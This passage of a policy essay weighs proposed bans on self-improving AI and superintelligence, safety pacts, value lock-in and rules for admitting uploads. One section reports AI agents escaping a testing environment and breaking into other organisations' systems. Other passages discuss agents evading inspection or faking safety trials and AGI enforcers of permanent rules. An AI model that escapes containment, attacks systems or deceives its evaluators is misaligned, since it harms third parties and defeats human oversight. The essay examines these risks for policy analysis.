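Representative Ro Khanna plans a bill that comes close to testing whether a model changes its own goals. It would ban AI models that recursively improve themselves, and models that alter their own basic goals or the controls that contain them and shut them down. The ban would last until federal safeguards exist and an agency approves. *Civilizational extinction risk* (Stan, 2026) takes these terms from a news report based on Khanna's summary, so the bill's final wording may differ.

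A literal test of whether an agent's goals have changed would count against the many students who go to university partly to find out what they want. It would also be hard to apply to an upload, whose memories and goals may not be separate. If she deletes her memory of the man who killed her brother, she may lose her wish for revenge without changing anything labelled as a goal, and most people would think her less dangerous afterwards.

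Dangerous change is hard to tell from ordinary growth in an AI because nobody can inspect its goals directly. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues) points out that an AI's behaviour comes out of automated training, and that nobody can give it a particular goal by adjusting its weights by hand. An official would therefore have to infer from behaviour whether its core objectives had changed. An agent that had wanted to seize power from the beginning would pass anyway, because its goals would not have changed.

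The parts of Khanna's bill about containment and shutdown avoid most of this problem. An auditor can check whether a program has tampered with its off switch without knowing its goals, which makes this a conduct-based rule. The bill also includes criminal penalties for employees who disable safeguards, so it doesn't depend entirely on controlling the AI. The rule would be much harsher if a shield later applied it to uploads, because an upload who disabled her own off switch might only be trying to stay alive, like a prisoner who escapes execution.

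### Changes that nobody can check

The remaining test allows any change that an inspector can check, so approval would last as long as the checking did. This seems to answer the defender's worry, but a student's education would fail the test because no inspector can read her brain. Societies let students graduate without such an inspection because they have long experience of how people turn out, and because police and courts can usually cope with the worst of them. This judgment about humans in general rests on a record that no new kind of being could have.

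An upload might be easier to inspect than the student. A computer could log exactly which parts of the upload's memory had changed, though working out what the edit did to her character would be much harder. Inspectors could test a copy of her, but making the copy would create another person.

A new AI model is the hardest case. According to Common Dreams, Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argue that scientists and regulators don't know how to reliably determine a model's future dangers. They fear that case-by-case approval would let companies "continue dangerously but now with a stamp of approval". If they are right about the science, this test would currently forbid training a powerful new model, even if people did it without any help from AI. The problem would then be making a powerful mind that nobody could check, and self-improvement is only one way to do that.

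An advantage of the test is that it becomes less restrictive as inspection improves, without a new law. But applying it strictly to every agent before inspection improves would come close to creating the "fossilized world" that Bostrom wanted to avoid.

Some proposals would require humans to approve an AI system's self-improvement rather than understand it. *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, a campaign run by the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, urges governments to reach an international agreement by the end of 2026. One of its example red lines would prohibit AI systems capable of "replicating or significantly improving themselves without explicit human authorization". The campaign doesn't endorse any specific red line, and it credits this one to a consensus of senior Chinese and American scientists. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* also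 includes a red line headed "Autonomous Replication or Improvement".

The campaign's wording would not apply to the student, because it covers only AI. But "significantly" needs a definition, and a company could authorise its AI to train a successor that neither the company nor the AI understood. Authorisation makes somebody responsible for the decision, but it makes the decision safer only if that person has time to examine the successor and is willing to refuse.

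Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute would mostly measure computing power instead. Their draft agreement, led by the United States and China, would prohibit training runs of more than 10^24 calculations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. They want to stop progress, perhaps for decades, before AI can automate AI research.

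Inspectors can count chips without deciding what an AI wants or whether it has improved "itself". However, better methods keep producing more capable models from the same amount of computing, so the draft also restricts research that advances towards superintelligence. Officials would again have to separate dangerous learning from ordinary learning. A limit on training would miss the upload's edit, which might need hardly any computing. The draft would separately forbid anyone to keep more than the equivalent of 16 advanced AI chips outside monitored facilities. If running an upload took more than that, every upload would have to run in a monitored facility.

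### The agents that broke into other people's systems

The clearest evidence for caution is what AI agents did in 2026. In July, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a testing environment, reached the internet and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *House Lawmakers Introduce Bipartisan AI Kill Switch Bill*, from the office of Rep. Ted Lieu, describes the incident and a bill that followed within days. Common Dreams' *El-Sayed Releases Policy Proposal to Get AI Development 'Under Control'* reports that OpenAI's agents also hacked an Australian government healthcare website and that the company was slow to disclose its breaches.

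These incidents weaken the case for relying on inspection, because an agent that can escape a testing environment might also evade inspection. They also show that a leading developer could fail to contain its own systems.

The reports are much weaker evidence about self-modification. They describe agents attacking somebody else's computers, which an agent can do without changing its own goals or design. A ban on self-improvement wouldn't have prevented the attacks, but better containment might have. The reports are also weak evidence about digital minds in general. The agents at Hugging Face were models that one company had trained, whereas an upload would get her motives from a human life, so their behaviour is a poor guide to hers.

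### Bans on superintelligence

Another approach is to limit how capable an AI may become, however it gains its capabilities. The best-known example is a statement organised by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported it on 22 October 2025, and more than 50,000 people had signed it when the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* covered it.

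*Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. The signatories call for a prohibition on developing it until scientists broadly agree that the work will be done "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports it.

Signatories read the statement differently. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist, says it is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. Another signatory, writing in Asia Times, calls it an "unequivocal call for a global ban". The wording supports both readings, since it proposes a ban that can be lifted. But meeting the safety condition wouldn't be enough to lift it, because the public must also consent and could refuse for reasons unrelated to danger.

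Below the ceiling, an AI could change itself freely. This avoids the problem of defining self-modification as long as the ceiling depends only on what a system can do now. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, goes further and includes any AI system that "exhibits or can easily be modified to exhibit" abilities that match or exceed human ones across a broad range of tasks. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits the bill would ban.

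Taken literally, the summary would also cover an upload of an ordinary schoolteacher, if the law counted her as an AI system, because a working copy of a human would match human performance across a broad range of tasks. The new federal agency's duties would include supervising "the destruction of artificial superintelligence", so a law that appears only to ban creation would lead to her destruction. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* (2026) describes the House bill's definition as AI that surpasses human abilities across most fields. That definition would probably exclude her.

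The same bill would pause advanced AI development until the agency had its staff and rules. During the pause, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a system whose training took at least 10^25 calculations. Without an exception, the pause could stop a developer from retraining a model to remove a dangerous fault. Both versions of the bill went to committee in September 2026, and Sanders plans to revive it in January, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that a British bill has the same aim.

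### Bostrom's safety pacts

Under all these rules, an official decides. Bostrom suggests a more personal safeguard for agents who want new abilities but fear that their basic values might drift. Under one of his safety pacts, someone the agent trusts may undo a change that the agent's earlier self would have rejected. An upload could give this authority, for a limited time, to a copy of herself made just before the change.

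Suppose a self-modifying agent keeps a copy of her earlier self, then installs a module that makes her a better negotiator and finds that she has started to lie easily. The copy, which still has her old scruples, notices the difference and restores her. It knows her earlier values better than any inspector could, and this safeguard doesn't require a law that defines dangerous change for everyone.

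Suppose an eighteenth-century slaveholder made such a pact before travelling abroad. He meets abolitionists, comes home convinced that slavery is wrong, and prepares to free the people he has enslaved. The friend he appointed, who also owns slaves, correctly judges that the man who left would have been appalled, and changes him back. The pact has worked as designed in both cases, because it protects the earlier self's values and so blocks moral growth as effectively as it blocks corruption.

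One could repair the rule by asking what the earlier self would have thought after hearing all the new reasons. Bostrom hints at this when he suggests studying how such pacts relate to ideal observer theory, which says roughly that what is right is what a fully informed and impartial judge would approve of. The slaveholder might have approved of his own conversion if he had first understood what slavery was like for the enslaved. But somebody has to judge whether he would have, and his friend is badly placed to do it.

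The time limit may help more. With a 30-day limit, the copy could catch a sudden turn to dishonesty but couldn't undo a conviction that took ten years to form. The copy could still undo the slaveholder's conversion if it came quickly, and a corrupted agent would know how long it had to pretend. The copy is also a problem because she is a person who will presumably want to go on living her own life after the 30 days.

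Safety pacts are also a poor defence for anyone else. A violent man could appoint a violent friend, who would reverse any treatment that made him gentle. Similarly, if an AI oversaw its own successor and its developers corrected a mistaken goal in the successor, the older AI would be entitled to restore it. The developers could appoint themselves instead, but the pact would then protect their values rather than the AI's.

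## How could present judgments about acceptable life become permanent?

A defensive prohibition could preserve the values of a whole civilisation, whereas a safety pact preserves one agent's values for as long as the pact lasts. An automated shield might enforce the prohibition for ever, so that present judgments about which kinds of beings may exist would bind everyone who came later. People today have poor grounds for many of these judgments, which is a good reason not to make them permanent, but admitting a new kind of being can also be permanent.

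### Is disgust a guide to which lives are acceptable?

Many people find the idea of a cloned child or an uploaded grandmother disgusting. After British scientists cloned Dolly the sheep, the American bioethicist Leon Kass (1998) argued in *The Wisdom of Repugnance* that people should take such disgust seriously. He admitted that "revulsion is not an argument" and that people now calmly accept some things that once revolted them. But he thought that in crucial cases repugnance expresses a "deep wisdom" that reason can't fully put into words. He said hardly anyone could give a complete argument against incest between consenting adults or eating human flesh, and he didn't see this as a reason to distrust their horror.

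Kass therefore put the burden of proof on anyone who wants to dismiss a widespread repugnance as timidity or superstition. This resembles threat by default, with disgust in place of danger. In *Preventing a Brave New World*, he endorsed a bill against human cloning partly because it would give people some control over the broader set of technologies that threatened to bring about a "post-human" future.

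A friend once asked Kass whether he would defend asexual reproduction as natural if people had always reproduced that way and somebody then invented sexual reproduction. Kass replied that human life could not have existed without sex. Sexual animals have to look for partners, and he thought human love and sociability grew out of that search. This may be right about evolution, but it doesn't show that a mind needs sex in order to love, since an upload who reproduced by copying herself could still miss her husband.

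McConnell and Kennett (2016), in *Reasons, Reflection, and Repugnance*, object that Kass gives no way to tell wise repugnance from a dislike of anything strange. Kass himself disapproves of licking ice cream in public. Disgust can also have an irrelevant cause. In one experiment, people judged characters in short stories more harshly if they read the stories at a filthy desk. In another, people hypnotised to feel disgust at a neutral word condemned a character more severely when the story contained that word. McConnell and Kennett advise caution about these results, but their historical examples don't depend on the experiments. In 1912 Viscount Helmsley told the House of Commons that suffragettes' use of force was "little short of nauseating and disgusting", and majorities once found interracial marriage repugnant.

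Feelings can be wiser than arguments. Huckleberry Finn believes he ought to hand over Jim, who has escaped from slavery, but his compassion stops him. Experts also make good decisions quickly by intuition, but they need slower reflection to become experts, and nobody has had any practice at judging uploads. McConnell and Kennett conclude that repugnance may alert people to a need for caution but has no authority "to end the conversation".

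An automated ban based on disgust could remain in force after the disgust had faded. Polls cited by McConnell and Kennett show that opposition to human cloning fell from about 90% to 80% in 15 years. Roache and Clarke, in *Bioconservatism, Bioliberalism, and Repugnance*, think Kass places the burden of proof on the wrong side. Most Western societies expect the state to have compelling reasons, usually a risk of significant harm to others, before it stops sane adults from doing what they want.

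### The reversal test, applied to length of life

People who feel no disgust may still prefer the world they know only because it is familiar. Bostrom and Ord (2006), in *The Reversal Test*, illustrate this status quo bias with a survey of electricity customers in California. One group had much more reliable but more expensive service than the other, and researchers offered both groups the same six combinations of price and reliability. About 60% of the customers with reliable service and 58% of those with poor service preferred to keep what they had. Under 6% of each group chose the other group's service.

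Bostrom and the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a way to detect this bias in arguments about enhancement. They ask anyone who thinks increasing a trait would have bad consequences whether reducing it would be bad too. Someone who says yes should explain why the present level is better than the levels on either side of it. This needs explaining because most traits could take a wide range of values, and only a few of those can be better than the values around them.

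In *Beyond Therapy*, a report with a foreword by Kass, the US President's Council on Bioethics expressed many qualms about extending healthy life. The Council added that it would not favour shortening it and did not regard the present average as ideal. American life expectancy had risen by thirty years in the previous century. If people in 1900 had acted on similar qualms, they might have prevented an increase that the Council did not want to reverse.

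Bostrom and Ord consider four ways to defend the present level of a trait, and all of them can be tried on lifespan:

- Evolution may already have found the best value. But evolution favours leaving descendants, which isn't the same as living well, and modern conditions differ greatly from those in which humans evolved.
- Changing might cost too much. Governments would have to rewrite pension rules, for instance, but they would pay that cost once and the benefits would continue.
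- Longer lives might have terrible effects that nobody has foreseen. They might also have wonderful ones, so uncertainty alone doesn't favour the present.
- Some moral views count only benefits to people who exist already or will exist whatever we decide. But many of those people would like to live longer.

A better defence of present lifespans is that death removes dictators. An unlimited lifespan could make a tyrant's rule permanent, whereas twenty more years would only prolong it, so the danger might rise sharply at some point above the present lifespan. Bostrom and Ord ask for this kind of specific reason, although it might justify limiting time in power instead of lifespan.

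They also have a second test, which makes it harder to appeal to the burdens of change. Suppose people live for 80 years and a pollutant is about to reduce this to 70. Doctors offer a permanent treatment that slows ageing enough to restore the lost ten years, and nearly everyone would accept it. Decades later the pollutant disappears, so people will now live to 90. If they shouldn't take up heavy smoking to get back to 80, there is a strong initial case that the treatment would have been good even without the pollutant.

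The tests don't support every change. Making everyone four inches taller would bring no obvious benefit, and people would have to alter clothes, buildings and vehicles. Bostrom and Ord concede that their first test is less decisive for very large changes, because a best value is more likely to lie within a wide range than a narrow one. Clarke (2016) argues that the test is useful in fewer circumstances than they recognise, and that they missed a way to meet its burden of proof. So the test is most useful against a ban on modest enhancement. It is much less useful for posthumans, and it is hard to apply to uploads, because no single trait can be increased gradually until a person becomes software.

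### Can anyone judge a life before living it?

The philosopher L. A. Paul gives a more general reason to doubt judgments about very different lives. In *Transformative Experience*, she imagines that you have one chance to become a vampire who drinks only the blood of humanely farmed animals. Your friends and relatives have all done it and say it is fabulous, but they are judging the change by tastes that it gave them. You can't know what being a vampire is like until you become one, and by then you may want different things.

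Crockett (2026) explains in *Transformative Experience*, an entry in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, that transformative experiences teach people something they couldn't have learned in any other way and also change their deepest preferences. Becoming a parent does both, but tasting a durian fruit for the first time does only the first.

Paul (2015), in *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting*, argues that it isn't rational to decide whether to have a child based on what you think being a parent would be like for you. If she is right, it is also a mistake to ban posthumans because you imagine their lives as cold and empty, or to welcome them because you imagine bliss. *Destiny and Desire* adds that radical enhancement would change the standards people use to judge it, so a posthuman's satisfaction would not prove that the enhancement had been good.

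Sharadin (2015) thinks Paul's argument is mistaken, and *Expecting the Unexpected* calls it fallacious and proposes a more nuanced account of how people know what they value. *My thoughts on L. A. Paul's "Transformative Experience"* (2025), a post on a statistics blog, repeats its author's 2013 view that people can decide rationally whether to have children. The critics' case is easier to make about parenthood than it would be about posthumans, because anyone thinking of having a child can watch other families and ask parents how it turned out.

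If Paul is right, a shield's designers can't estimate the loss from barring a harmless kind by imagining its life, and the ban ensures that no member of that kind exists to tell them about it. But her argument doesn't affect bans based only on danger. Biologists can predict that a mirror bacterium might kill people without imagining its life.

### May people protect what they already value?

Even if people can't judge posthuman lives, they may know what they would lose by becoming posthuman. In *Letter from Agar to Danaher on latest IEET articles*, Agar argues that advocates of radical enhancement underrate these losses. Many of the experiences that matter most to us depend on human-level capacities. We value Jane Austen's novels for what we learn from them about human beings, and we value our distinctively human ways of relating to the people closest to us. A mind far beyond ours might find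 both uninteresting.

This reply doesn't require anyone to show that a posthuman life would be bad, just as a person can reasonably keep a marriage without proving that no other would be happier. Political conservatism rests on a similar attachment. Roache and Clarke describe conservatives as people who want to keep whatever they value in their society and fear that interfering with one part may cause unforeseen damage to other parts. Roache and Savulescu, in *Enhancing Conservatism*, think supporters of enhancement have too often dismissed these values and so misunderstood their opponents.

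Agar quotes the philosopher John Danaher, who asks why people couldn't become posthuman gradually. Bostrom and Ord make a similar point when they compare enhancement to growing up. Children change profoundly and lose some of their pleasures, but hardly anyone thinks it is bad for them to become adults. The comparison is imperfect because a child grows into a kind of life that adults already know.

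Agar's argument gives a person good reason to refuse radical enhancement, and gives a society reason to protect unenhanced people's freedom to live as they like. It doesn't show that unenhanced people may stop everyone else from enhancing themselves, because if only some people changed, the rest could still enjoy Austen. Supporters of a ban would also have to argue that the two ways of life can't coexist, perhaps because competition among minds would eventually eliminate the human way of life.

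### From a judgment to a permanent rule

A judgment of this kind becomes dangerous when nobody can correct it. Value lock-in is a state in which one set of values governs the future and can no longer be changed. A defensive prohibition could contribute to it in four steps:

1. People decide that a kind of being is unacceptable or too dangerous, and the shield's designers write that into its rules. The critics of Kass, along with Bostrom, Ord and Paul, give reasons to expect mistakes here.
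2. The shield prevents anyone from making such beings, so none of them exists to object. This is an inference from how creation bans work.
3. Everyone who later reviews the ban belongs to a population that the ban has shaped. This is partly an inference too, although the philosopher William MacAskill argues something similar about societies that design their own descendants.
4. Automated enforcement continues after the people who set it up have died or changed their minds. MacAskill argues for this possibility at length in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), drawing on earlier work by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman.

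Because of the second step, the history of mistaken repugnance is less reassuring than it looks. Women couldn't vote in 1912, but they could march, write and argue with their husbands. Interracial couples could live next door to people who disapproved of them. In both cases, people changed their minds partly because the supposedly repugnant people were there and turned out to be ordinary, but uploads who had never existed couldn't influence anyone in these ways.

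The third step is weaker than the second, because a population without uploads can still change its mind about them. People can read novels, listen to philosophers, or want to become uploads themselves. The step is much stronger if the same authorities also control what future people want. MacAskill points out that societies may one day choose the preferences of the AI systems they create, and perhaps of their biological children. A post-AGI dictatorship might then need no surveillance, because it would have designed citizens who never rebel. The people who set up a shield could likewise create a population that sincerely approves of the ban.

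A ban could become permanent without anyone having bad motives. MacAskill expects rapid progress in AI to give governments strong reasons to develop ways to secure their power, at least temporarily. Widespread surveillance, for example, could help them prevent catastrophes such as attacks with biological weapons. He also notes that failing to lock in one's values might seem reckless, since few people want to risk leaving the future to fascists.

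### MacAskill's case that lasting control is possible

MacAskill was answering the objection that the effects of everything people do now, short of causing extinction, will eventually fade. He prefers the term "persistent path-dependence", which means that an event could easily have gone another way and its effects last for a large part of civilisation's future. This can happen even if the resulting state isn't inescapable, since the people in power might always be able to change the rules but never want to.

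As Finnveden and colleagues define it, lock-in happens when the range of likely long-run outcomes becomes much narrower, which doesn't require all change to stop. A civilisation that banned digital minds would have locked in the composition of its population even if it went on changing its governments, religions and music for a million years.

He describes four technologies that could give people this kind of control:

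- **Institutions enforced by AGI.** A government could train an artificial general intelligence to understand a constitution and to want to enforce it, then give it control of the police and army. It would store copies in several places in case one was destroyed. As the enforcers learned new things, it could reload the original version to check that they still had the same goals.
- **Immortal beings.** If Stalin had been able to upload himself, he could have filled the Politburo, the police and the army with his own copies.
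- **Designed beings.** Parents and rulers have never been able to fix what the next generation will value. With enough control over minds, they could.
- **Self-modification.** A religious zealot could make their own faith immune to any future evidence, and social pressure might lead many ordinary people to do something similar with the accepted opinions of their time.

The AGI-enforced constitution would include its own defensive prohibition. MacAskill says the system would have to watch for and prevent any attempt to build military or police AIs that weren't loyal to it. That ban is narrow, but it would become much broader if the enforcer treated every independent digital mind as a potential soldier, as Goertzel's AI Nanny might.

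Past rulers tried to make their judgments permanent with simpler tools, and some failed while others succeeded. Mary I burned Protestants and ordered everyone to attend Catholic Mass, but within a few years Elizabeth I had outlawed the Mass. That reversal was possible because Mary died, and an immortal queen would have prevented it. Pope Innocent III's crusade against the Cathars, an unorthodox Christian sect in southern France, killed about 200,000 people, and by 1350 Catharism had disappeared from Europe.

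Power also doesn't have to be permanent at first. MacAskill imagines a world government that can secure itself for ten years, uses them to secure the next twenty, and uses those to secure the next forty. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Lengthening the terms lets a government rule far longer with the same number of renewals. If it has a 90% chance of surviving each renewal (an invented figure), its chance of surviving 20 is 0.9^20, or about 12%. A government that survives all 20 will have ruled for 210 years by the end of its last term if every term lasts ten years, but for about 21 million years if each term is twice as long as the one before.

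A supposedly temporary ban, such as the one Goertzel's Nanny would enforce, could last in the same way if each renewal made the shield better able to secure the next one.

MacAskill expects the variance in the value of the future to fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or a takeover by AI. Variance measures how widely the possible outcomes differ. This fall would reduce the standard deviation, a more intuitive measure of spread, by only about 18%, so on his estimate most of the uncertainty would remain in 2100. He says he isn't confident that the events he describes will happen. His figure also covers far more than defensive prohibitions, including who rules and who settles space, so it isn't an estimate of how likely a ban on new beings is to become permanent.

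### Would new beings make the future less stable?

Lock-in may be possible even in a world of immortal minds and self-modifying agents, which one might expect to prevent it. MacAskill accepts that civilisation's history of constant change is a natural objection, but answers that past change doesn't guarantee future change. A roulette ball moves unpredictably while the wheel spins, but it always ends up in one slot. In the past, people lost control because they died, made mistakes, faced new inventions or lost wars. Advanced technology could remove the first two causes, and eventually there may be few important inventions left to make. Wars might also stop changing who rules if one power dominated the world, or if defence became much easier than attack.

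A reader made a sharper version of the objection in a comment on Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, MacAskill's summary of his paper. Many immortal beings with conflicting values might fight for ever or until some of them won, and some might want to create beings whose values differed from their own. The result would then be no more settled than the evolution of life on Earth. MacAskill's argument about defence partly answers this, since rivals who can't conquer each other might keep what they have indefinitely. But nobody knows whether defence will have that advantage, and even secure neighbours could persuade each other to change their values.

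An agent who often modifies herself may drift a long way from her original values, but a zealot could use the same ability to prevent any drift. The zealot's decision is permanent, so fixed values could spread even if few agents adopt them each year. Suppose that each year 1% of the agents who are still open to change fix their values, and that none of them ever reverses it. After a century 63% would have fixed values, and after three centuries 95%. The trend could fail if people kept creating enough new minds that were open to change.

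If the reader is right, the objection counts against the ban. New kinds of beings would be among the few things that could disturb a settled order, so banning them would make that order more stable. MacAskill mentions the physicist Max Planck's view that science advances as older generations die and newer ones with better ideas replace them. If morality advances in a similar way, a civilisation of very long-lived humans that admitted no new minds would have lost an important way to correct its moral mistakes.

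### Admitting new beings can be irreversible too

Supporters of a ban can also use MacAskill's argument. Suppose a government admits a digital mind that can copy itself freely and has permanently fixed its values. Its copies soon outnumber everyone else and take over the institutions that could have limited them. Their values now govern the future, and the people who might have objected no longer have the power to do so. This is a problem for anyone who opposes defensive prohibitions because they are irreversible, since admitting the wrong beings could lock in values just as firmly as excluding the right ones.

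Whether it is easier to undo a mistaken admission or a mistaken ban depends on the beings and on the rule. Admission is hardest to undo when the beings multiply quickly, can't change their minds and can seize power. Suppose a state admits 100 uploads and takes three years to notice that this was a mistake. If their number doubles every year, there will be 800 by then. If it doubles every month, and enough computers exist to run them, there will be nearly seven trillion. If the uploads had moral status, the state would have no decent way to remove even 800 of them, though it could still restrict further copying, argue with them and wait for them to change.

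A wrongful ban is easiest to undo when humans still enforce it. They can repeal it, and the beings it kept out can still be created later if anyone knows how. Some losses are permanent even then, because people who hoped to be uploaded may have died waiting. The ban becomes as irreversible as the worst decision to admit a new kind of being if its enforcer accepts no amendments, or if the authorities have redesigned the population to approve of the ban.

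| Decision | Easier to undo | Harder to undo |
|---|---|---|
| Barring a harmless kind | People enforce the ban and can repeal it | An AGI enforces the ban and resists repeal |
| Admitting a dangerous kind | The beings are few, copy slowly and can change their values | The beings copy rapidly, have fixed values and hold power |

The symmetry therefore holds for some beings but not others. A mirror bacterium belongs in the bottom right of the table, with evolution taking the place of fixed values, so banning it is clearly the more reversible choice. An upload who couldn't copy herself and was as open to persuasion as anyone else would be no harder to live with than a human immigrant, and permanently banning her would risk more harm than it prevented. Much of the danger comes from free copying and fixed values, and a mind made of any material can have or lack either one.

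Unmodified humans can also cause lock-in. A group of them with an obedient AGI could enforce their constitution forever. Barring uploads and posthumans would not stop them, and would remove some of the people who might have resisted.

### Is a safe but frozen civilisation a catastrophe?

If the ban holds, humanity might survive in comfort while nothing much stranger than a human being ever exists. In a 2013 paper, Bostrom defined existential risk broadly enough to include some futures like this. His definition covers the early extinction of intelligent life that began on Earth and any permanent and drastic loss of that life's potential for a good future. Two of his categories of existential risk apply to a civilisation that survives.

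In permanent stagnation, humanity never reaches technological maturity, the point at which its productivity and control over nature are close to the highest achievable. A shield that permanently blocked nanotechnology, powerful AI and every other dangerous invention would produce this result, even if nobody suffered under it. In flawed realisation, humanity reaches maturity but achieves only a small part of the value it could have. For example, a civilisation might master every technology and spread across the galaxy, but still refuse to create anyone but unmodified humans.

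It is harder to say whether that second civilisation belongs in Bostrom's category. A civilisation that filled a galaxy with human lives would have achieved most of what was possible if those lives are about as good as lives can be, but very little if posthuman lives could be thousands of times better. Paul's argument suggests people now can't settle this by imagining posthuman lives, and a permanent ban would prevent anyone from settling it later.

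Bostrom's classification, like his worry about competition, assumes that it is a loss when good lives never happen. Someone who rejects that premise may see nothing catastrophic in a contented world that never changes, but could still object on behalf of living people who wanted to change or to live longer. On either view, a delay is different from a permanent halt. Goertzel's 200 years would be a tiny part of a future lasting millions of years, as long as the Nanny really did give up control.

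Most people would still choose the frozen civilisation over extinction, since everyone alive gets to stay alive. But the comparison is less simple over the very long run. MacAskill's paper estimates that if humans died out and most other mammals survived, another species would more likely than not develop a civilisation in the hundreds of millions of years before the Earth becomes uninhabitable. A shield that lasted as long and treated every rival species as a threat would also prevent that.

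## What rules could stop dangerous beings and still leave room for new ones?

Four kinds of rule might stop mirror bacteria without freezing civilisation in its current form. Under a conduct-based rule, a shield would act only when a being did something dangerous. Under conditional admission, a new kind would stay in containment until it passed a safety test. A temporary ban would exclude a new kind until a fixed date. Different jurisdictions could also admit different beings, as long as they all enforced a shared minimum of protection.

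| Rule | What it stops | What it lets through | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conduct-based rule | Attacks, theft and other listed acts | Any being that behaves well | The shield acts too late, or a patient enemy fools it |
| Conditional admission | Kinds that haven't passed the test | Kinds that pass | No one can pass the test, or a dangerous being can fake it |
| Temporary ban | Every member of the kind, for a time | Everything, once the ban expires | Lawmakers renew it out of habit, or it lapses while the danger remains |
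| Separate jurisdictions | Breaches of the shared minimum | Any kind that one jurisdiction accepts | Harm crosses borders, or nobody accepts the newcomers |

We can compare the rules by asking how each would treat a hypothetical community of 500 uploads. They live on rented servers, support themselves as translators and bookkeepers, and have never hurt anyone. They now ask the state for recognition, meaning protection from deletion, the right to own their servers and, eventually, the right to vote.

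### When a conduct-based rule acts too late

A shield with a conduct-based rule would leave the 500 alone, since they have done nothing wrong. But their landlord could still delete them unless the law counted deletion as an attack. So lawmakers have to decide whom the rule protects as well as what it forbids.

The rule works only if someone can respond before the being has multiplied too far. If a response takes 30 minutes, a replicator that doubles every 100 seconds, roughly the speed in Kurzweil's scenario, will double 18 times first, multiplying its numbers by about 262,000. Uploads who doubled every month would hardly increase in half an hour, but with enough computers they could outnumber the state's voters before a two-year lawsuit ended. Lawmakers could deal with this by making unlicensed copying the offence, because it happens early and inspectors can count copies. That wouldn't help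 with a mirror bacterium in a pond, because its spread might already be irreversible by the time anyone noticed it copying.

Someone also has to watch for violations. Peterson, Miller and Duettmann, in *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks*, think detecting dangerous work with molecular machines would take about as much monitoring as a pervasive surveillance state. They prefer automated monitors that reveal information to humans only when they detect something that meets criteria agreed in advance. The Foresight Institute compares this to a bomb-sniffing dog, which reports explosives in a bag but nothing else about the bag's contents.

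For the uploads, a monitor of this kind could report how many copies were running and keep everything else secret. Uploads would need that limit more than humans do. An inspector who searches a biologist's laboratory can't read the biologist's mind, but an upload's private thoughts are on the same machine as everything else she does.

### A test that a harmless being could pass

Conditional admission suits beings who might cause harm before anyone could respond. The proposed ban on mirror life partly works this way, since it could be lifted if there were good enough evidence of safety. The 500 uploads would spend a trial period on isolated servers, with limits on copying, and would gain recognition if they passed.

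Peterson and colleagues describe six ways, drawn from economics and computer security, to get an agent to do what someone else wants: choosing the agent carefully, inspecting its insides, limiting what it is allowed to do, explaining the request clearly, rewarding cooperation and monitoring the results. Each method can make up for weaknesses in the others. For example, limiting an upload's powers doesn't stop her from misusing those she still has if she would profit from it, so it helps to make honest work more rewarding than misuse.

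Engineers can test the container more rigorously than the being inside it. Peterson and colleagues' best example of secure software is seL4, a small operating-system core. It has a mathematical proof of security and withstood a full-scale trial attack that, they say, no other software had survived. The proof holds only if its model of the hardware is accurate. Nobody has a comparable proof for a person's character, so a test of the uploads would have to rely on their behavior.

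If one upload in 100 were violent in any given year, the chance that all 500 would complete a year-long trial without violence would be 0.99^500, or less than 1%. A trial with no violence would therefore be good evidence that the rate is lower than one in 100. But if the rate were one in 10,000, the chance of no violence would be 0.9999^500, or about 95%, so the state would learn almost nothing from the trial about a danger that rare. This would matter a great deal if a single violent upload could cause a catastrophe, but it might not if a violent upload could do only as much harm as a violent human. The calculation also assumes that the 500 uploads are independent, and copies of the same few people would be weaker evidence.

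The state should announce in advance what rate of harm it will accept from new beings, and the rate among humans is an obvious benchmark. Without a figure, officials could reject any result by asking for another year of evidence.

A dangerous upload might also behave perfectly until the trial ended. And confining people who have committed no crime is a serious matter. The 500 might agree to a year of it in exchange for recognition, but a fairer agreement would require the state to admit them if it missed its own deadline.

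Containment also does nothing about beings whose makers never apply for permission. Peterson and colleagues expect that even if the first artificial general intelligence were perfectly contained, knowledge of how to build one would spread quickly, and other people would build and release their own.

### Bans that expire

Rost wants exclusion laws like those in Idaho and Utah to include a way to reconsider them. He suggests in The Regulatory Review that Oklahoma's bill could have been written to expire after ten years unless legislators renewed it, as parts of the Patriot Act and the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act were. At the least, he thinks, such laws should require the legislature to review the ban if a body such as the National Academies finds that the scientific understanding of AI cognition has materially changed.

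An expiry date changes which side has to win the vote. The uploads' supporters need a majority in both chambers, and usually the governor's signature, to repeal a permanent ban. If the ban is due to expire, the ban's supporters need the same to keep it. Rost's trigger is weaker, because a legislature can review a law and leave it unchanged. His examples are also a little discouraging, since Congress has renewed surveillance powers many times.

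Rost compares a standing review to the United Kingdom's Animal Sentience Committee, which he says advises Parliament as the science develops. A similar committee on digital minds could consider the uploads' case without waiting for ten years to pass or for the National Academies to issue a report. But it could only advise, so a government could ignore conclusions it found inconvenient.

Reviews are useful only if someone has gathered evidence beforehand. In 1996 Congress barred the Centers for Disease Control from spending money to promote gun control. Rost points out that the law did not forbid research on gun violence, but funding for it fell by 96% anyway and stayed low for 24 years. A ban on uploads could have a similar effect on the study of digital minds, leaving legislators no better informed after ten years than at the start. The ban should therefore come with money for research.

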